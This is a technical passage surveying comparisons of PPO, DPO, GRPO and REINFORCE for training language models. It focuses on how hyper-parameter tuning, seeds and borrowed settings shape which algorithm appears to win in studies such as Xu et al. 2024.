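Patterson and colleagues' six-task comparison cost only about $40 by their estimate. They saved money only on the hyper-parameter search, since the final test used 250 runs per task, well above the minimum of 100. The tasks were also small, with runs of 20 minutes or less. Their DDPG comparison on 28 larger tasks took 1.3 years of GPU time with only 30 final runs per task.

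Jordan and colleagues conclude that researchers should make weaker claims from benchmarks and do more *scientific testing*, meaning controlled experiments on how an algorithm works. Of 144 empirical reinforcement-learning papers from NeurIPS 2022, 131 contained benchmarks and 51 contained such tests. Engstrom and colleagues' study of PPO's code details would count as scientific testing because it explained where PPO's lead over TRPO came from, which a ranking can't show.

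A test of this kind can take a lot of compute, and Jordan and colleagues ran each algorithm 100 times in their examples. But a researcher can choose a question that fits the available compute. If a task takes so much compute that only one run is possible, they suggest pausing the algorithm partway through training, swapping one component, training briefly, measuring the effect and restoring the saved state.

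## PPO against its rivals in training language models

PPO is one of the standard algorithms for training language models. These models have billions of weights, so running a hundred seeds per algorithm is impractical.

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model is the policy, the prompt and the tokens so far are the state, and the next token is the action. The whole answer usually gets one reward, either from a verifier, such as a program that tests the model's code, or from a reward model, a second network trained on human comparisons to predict which answers people prefer.

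Training starts from a network that can already write, and bad updates can destroy that ability. The usual objective therefore includes a penalty for moving away from a *reference model*, normally the starting network:

$$\mathbb E\Big[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\Big],$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $y$ the answer. The average of the logarithm is the KL divergence between the two models. TRPO limits how far the policy moves in one update, while this penalty limits how far it drifts over the whole of training. Its weight $\beta$ is an extra hyper-parameter. The discount factor is often 1, so that the reward at the end of a long answer counts in full for its first tokens.

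PPO has three main rivals in training language models. *DPO* (direct preference optimization) learns from a fixed set of answer pairs in which people preferred one answer to the other, and needs neither a reward model nor new answers during training. *GRPO* (group relative policy optimization) keeps PPO's clipping but samples a group of answers to each prompt. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one of four answers gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0, its advantage is 1.73 and theirs are −0.58. *REINFORCE*, an older policy gradient method, weights each answer by its reward, usually minus a simple baseline such as an average. Of these methods, only PPO needs a learned value function, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out.

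### DPO against a tuned PPO: Xu et al. 2024

By early 2024, DPO had some of the best results on academic benchmarks, although the makers of ChatGPT and Claude used PPO. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, asked whether PPO did badly on those benchmarks only because researchers had set it up poorly. They started from a public PPO implementation with a batch of 64 answers and added three changes cumulatively.

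The first was advantage normalization, the rescaling that hardly mattered in the Google study of simulated robots. The second was a larger batch, 512 by default. The third was a reference model that slowly follows the policy through a moving average of its weights, so that the penalty doesn't tie the policy too tightly to the starting network.

The table shows results on HH-RLHF, a dialogue task scored by a separate reward model, and on three difficulty levels of APPS, a set of programming problems. The APPS figures are the share of problems solved by at least one of five programs. Iterated DPO is a stronger version of DPO that trains on the model's own answers.

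| Method | HH-RLHF reward | APPS introductory | APPS interview | APPS competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.532 | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% |
| PPO, batch of 64 | 0.706 | 18.0% | 2.4% | 1.1% |
| + advantage normalization | 0.716 | 38.1% | 11.4% | 4.6% |
| + larger batch | 0.716 | 42.3% | 14.6% | 7.5% |
| + moving reference model | 0.718 | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% |
| Iterated DPO | 0.678 | 34.2% | 9.3% | 3.7% |

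On the programming problems, whether PPO wins depends on how well it is set up. Untuned PPO does far worse than iterated DPO and even leaves the model worse than it started, while PPO with all three changes beats iterated DPO. On dialogue, PPO leads even without the changes, which add only 0.012 to its reward.

Xu and colleagues credit the larger batch with the greatest benefit, but advantage normalization adds more at every level of APPS, including 20 points on introductory problems, against 4 for the batch. The order in which the changes were added may matter, since a larger batch might have stabilised PPO without normalization. The evidence is weakest for the moving reference model, which raised the share of solved problems on CodeContest, a harder programming benchmark, from 19.6% to 21.4%. These percentages match counts out of the 117 problems in the benchmark's validation set, so the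 gain is two problems.

Xu and colleagues tried several batch sizes for DPO and reported the best. They also tried three values of $\beta$ for DPO and four for PPO. On dialogue, PPO's worst value gave a reward of 0.629 and DPO's best gave 0.611, so no choice among these values would change the ranking. But the study fixed DPO's learning rate at 0.000001, does not report how many configurations of PPO were tried in total, and gives no seeds or error bars.

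PPO solved 22.4% of CodeContest's test problems, up from 15.2% for the starting model. Ordinary DPO solved none and often wrote meaningless code. Xu and colleagues blame the mismatch between the preference data and the model's own answers, though a total failure like this can also be a sign of bad settings.

One argument against DPO is that its objective does not directly constrain the probability of answers outside the data. Suppose there are three possible answers, and the data contain only one comparison, in which the first beat the second. DPO's loss is at its minimum whenever the second answer has zero probability and the first does not. A policy that gives the third answer with probability 0.9 and the first with probability 0.1 therefore has the same loss as one that always gives the first. PPO's penalty for departing from the reference model rules this out if that model never gives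 the third answer.

DPO's results depended heavily on the data. On SafeRLHF, a safety benchmark, 55.4% of DPO's answers were safe with one starting model, and 71.8% were safe after that model was trained further on safe answers. Removing pairs in which both answers were safe or both were unsafe raised the share to 95.8% but made the answers somewhat less helpful. PPO scored 99.5% even with the first starting model. A researcher's choices about data can therefore change DPO's reported score by as much as 40 points.

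Xu and colleagues' claim that PPO can surpass other methods "in all cases" is a little too strong. On SafeRLHF, iterated DPO gave safe answers slightly more often than PPO, though its answers were much less helpful. The smallest programming model, with 7 billion weights, solved 29.4% of the introductory problems after PPO and 30.0% after ordinary training on example solutions. On 100 dialogue prompts, GPT-4 preferred PPO's answer to DPO's in 42 cases and DPO's in 30, with 28 ties. Two equally good models would produce a gap that large about one time in five. Human judges gave a similar result, 45 to 29.

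### PPO and DPO since 2024

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), a follow-up, supports ranking PPO above DPO. It trained both algorithms on the same data, and PPO beat DPO on every data set. On average, PPO scored 1.3 points higher on reasoning, 2.9 on coding and 2.3 on safety, but 2.5 points lower on truthfulness.

A good PPO baseline is hard to produce. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) reports a PPO grid search over four learning rates and four penalties for answers that never end. The best of the 16 configurations did so poorly that the researchers left PPO out of the experiments on one of their three data sets. They refer readers to Xu and colleagues for a PPO that works.

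DPO also needs more tuning than it usually gets. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) used DPO to train five sizes of the language model Qwen3 with a grid of learning rates and $\beta$ values. They rated the models on the Elo scale, which chess uses to turn wins and losses into ratings. For the model with 4 billion weights, the best configuration scored about 295 points above the worst, which means it would win about 84% of comparisons between the two. DPO's gain over the starting model was only 176 points, and the worst configurations scored below the starting model.

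The best settings also transferred poorly. When Mahadik and colleagues moved the winning configuration from one preference data set to another, it was the worst of the nine shared configurations for the two largest models. Held-out loss is a poor guide too, since the configuration it favoured for the smallest model was the worst for chat. On the first data set the best $\beta$ was 0.01 at every model size, the lowest value they tried, whereas Xu and colleagues tried nothing below 0.05 for DPO. The tasks and models differ, so this doesn't prove that Xu and colleagues tuned DPO badly, but it does make their fixed learning rate and narrow range of $\beta$ a weakness.

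This study trained each configuration with only one seed, so luck accounts for part of the 295 points. Even with one seed each, the DPO training and the evaluations together took almost 12,000 hours on high-end graphics processors.

### Similar sweeps for PPO, GRPO and DPO

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) compared PPO, GRPO and DPO in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* and were unusually open about how they tuned them. They trained a model with 7 billion weights to give safe answers and one with 1 billion to summarise posts. They tried 13 configurations each of PPO and GRPO on safety and 15 each on summaries, and 18 of DPO on each task.

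They varied $\beta$ and the learning rate for all three algorithms. For GRPO they also varied the group size, for PPO the number of epochs and the sampling temperature (how random the answers are), and for DPO the batch size. A run's score is the largest gain in reward it reached within a fixed range of KL divergence from the starting model. The medians below are calculated from the published sweeps.

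| Algorithm | Safety: best | Median | Worst | Summaries: best | Median | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 2.117 | 2.066 | 1.886 | 0.282 | 0.253 | 0.175 |
| PPO | 2.084 | 1.698 | 0.918 | 0.214 | 0.145 | 0.011 |
| DPO | 1.690 | 1.361 | 0.512 | 0.218 | 0.194 | 0.044 |

GRPO and PPO are nearly level on safety when each uses its best configuration, but GRPO is well ahead with typical ones. GRPO's worst configuration beats ten of PPO's thirteen, so a comparison using one configuration of each would usually show a clear win for GRPO. DPO trails PPO on safety but is level with it on summaries. Monteiro Paes and colleagues discarded PPO's two best summary runs as too noisy, and without them PPO's best result is 0.187, behind DPO.

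Part of GRPO's apparent robustness comes from its narrower search range for learning rates. On the summarization task, its learning rates varied by a factor of two, while PPO's varied by a factor of 20. But GRPO's $\beta$ varied by a factor of 10,000 and its gain never fell below 0.175, which is decent evidence that GRPO tolerates a wide range of penalties on this task.

The 0.033 gap between the best safety runs is too small to mean anything, since two GRPO runs with identical listed settings scored 2.104 and 1.909, a difference about six times as large. DPO scored best on safety with the lowest learning rate and lowest $\beta$ in its grid, and best on summaries with the highest of both, so better values may lie outside the grid on both tasks. The configuration that scored best on safety reached only 0.105 on summaries, about half the best score.

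Monteiro Paes and colleagues also ran PPO and GRPO with five seeds each, this time scoring them by the area under the curve of reward against KL divergence, and the ranking reversed. On safety, PPO averaged 5.0 and GRPO 4.1, with no overlap between seeds. On summaries, PPO averaged 2.2 and GRPO 1.7.

However, the two measures may not cover the same range. The summary scores in the sweep cover divergences up to 7.96, and PPO's best gain in that range was 0.214, so the area over that range could be at most 1.7. Four of PPO's five seeds exceed that, so the areas probably extend to larger divergences. If they do, a run can score higher simply by drifting further from the starting model. The five seeds show that the result is repeatable, but not which measure is right.

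### Borrowed settings for PPO, GRPO and REINFORCE

Most comparisons report much less tuning. In *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), a different group from the 2024 study, trained language models to answer factual questions using a search engine. They changed the algorithm and kept the prompt, reward and data fixed. The scores are the share of exactly correct answers, averaged over seven benchmarks.

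| Algorithm | 7 billion weights | 3 billion weights | Answers sampled per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 0.437 | 0.328 | 5 |
| GRPO | 0.433 | 0.315 | 5 |
| PPO | 0.422 | 0.297 | 1 |

Xu, Lu and colleagues took the PPO and GRPO settings from one earlier paper and the REINFORCE settings from another, keeping shared settings equal where they could. They reported no search for any of the three algorithms and no repeated seeds, so each algorithm effectively got one configuration and one run per model size. GRPO's training often collapsed, but without a search it is impossible to tell whether the algorithm or its borrowed settings caused the collapses.

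*SD-Search* (2026) reports how much scores varied across five seeds for the 3-billion-parameter model on the same seven benchmarks. The standard deviations were mostly between 0.006 and 0.015, and above 0.02 on the smallest benchmark. That implies a standard deviation of roughly 0.005 to 0.012 for the average over all seven, depending on whether the benchmarks rise and fall together. REINFORCE's lead of 0.015 over PPO with the larger model could therefore easily be luck, though its lead of 0.031 with the smaller model probably isn't.

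Other choices changed PPO's score about as much as switching algorithms did. With the larger model, removing the prompt's instruction to reason before each search raised the score from 0.403 to 0.422, and changing the reward raised it further to 0.429. With the smaller model, changing the reward raised it from 0.297 to 0.321, which is above GRPO's score with the old reward.

The explanation for REINFORCE's win is also doubtful. Xu, Lu and colleagues attribute the win to REINFORCE avoiding the noisy group averages that GRPO depends on, but in their appendix they describe REINFORCE as estimating a baseline from five answers per prompt, just as GRPO does.

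### Other rankings, other settings

Other studies rank the same family of methods differently. According to the survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), PPO with $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ both set to 1 clearly beat REINFORCE++ (a REINFORCE variant) in the Logic-RL study, and GRPO came last. In *AgentGym-RL* (2025), GRPO beat REINFORCE++ by so much that a 3-billion-weight model trained with GRPO outscored a 7-billion-weight model trained with REINFORCE++. The tasks and models differ, so these results don't strictly contradict each other, but none supports a general ranking.

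The recommended settings also conflict. *Turn-PPO* (2025) reports that the value network's learning rate must be about five to ten times the policy's, or training can stall or diverge. Xu, Lu and colleagues set it to ten times the policy's, while Xu, Fu and colleagues got their strong PPO results in 2024 with a value learning rate half the policy's.

A setting that is safe for one algorithm can fail for a closely related one. *What Broke & Why* reports that GRPO's clipping threshold of 0.2 makes a GSPO run fail at once with invalid numbers. GSPO, a variant that computes one probability ratio for the whole answer, needs a threshold of about 0.0003. The guide also warns that a learning rate of 0.00001 makes small models collapse under GRPO, yet Xu, Fu and colleagues used that rate for PPO's policy.

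Copying one method's settings to the others can decide a comparison. *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs* (2025) reports an extensive hyper-parameter search for PPO on two tasks, after which GRPO and the other methods started from PPO's configuration. Starting every method from settings chosen for one of them probably favours that one, as on the robot arm.

The best group size for GRPO depends on how training is measured, as the best batch size for TRPO did. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) tested groups of 4 to 32 answers. Groups of 32 gave the most improvement for a given number of prompts, but small groups were better when computing power was limited.

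*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (Lian, 2025) compares the three methods on one small model with 1.5 billion weights. DAPO is a GRPO variant that replaces groups whose answers are all right or all wrong. Lian varied one setting at a time: the learning rate and a bonus for randomness in PPO, the group size and $\beta$ in GRPO, and the group size and the replacement rule in DAPO.

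For GRPO, a $\beta$ of 0.0075 or 0.01 worked best, and 0.04, the value its inventors had used for a larger model, was much worse. The best method overall was DAPO with its published replacement rule switched off.

Lian also showed how much test settings can affect scores. A separate small model, with no further training, scored 52.2 on a set of mathematics problems when its answers were limited to 2,500 tokens and 73.4 when the limit was 16,000.

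Noise between seeds may be a smaller problem for language models than for robots. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) reports results from three seeds for each of three versions of a programming task. The standard deviation of the success rate was at most about 0.5 percentage points for a model with 32 billion weights, and 0.7 to 1.0 for one with 7 billion. The 26-point gain that Xu, Fu and colleagues got by retuning PPO on introductory problems is far larger than these deviations, but REINFORCE's 0.4-point lead over GRPO on the search task is smaller.
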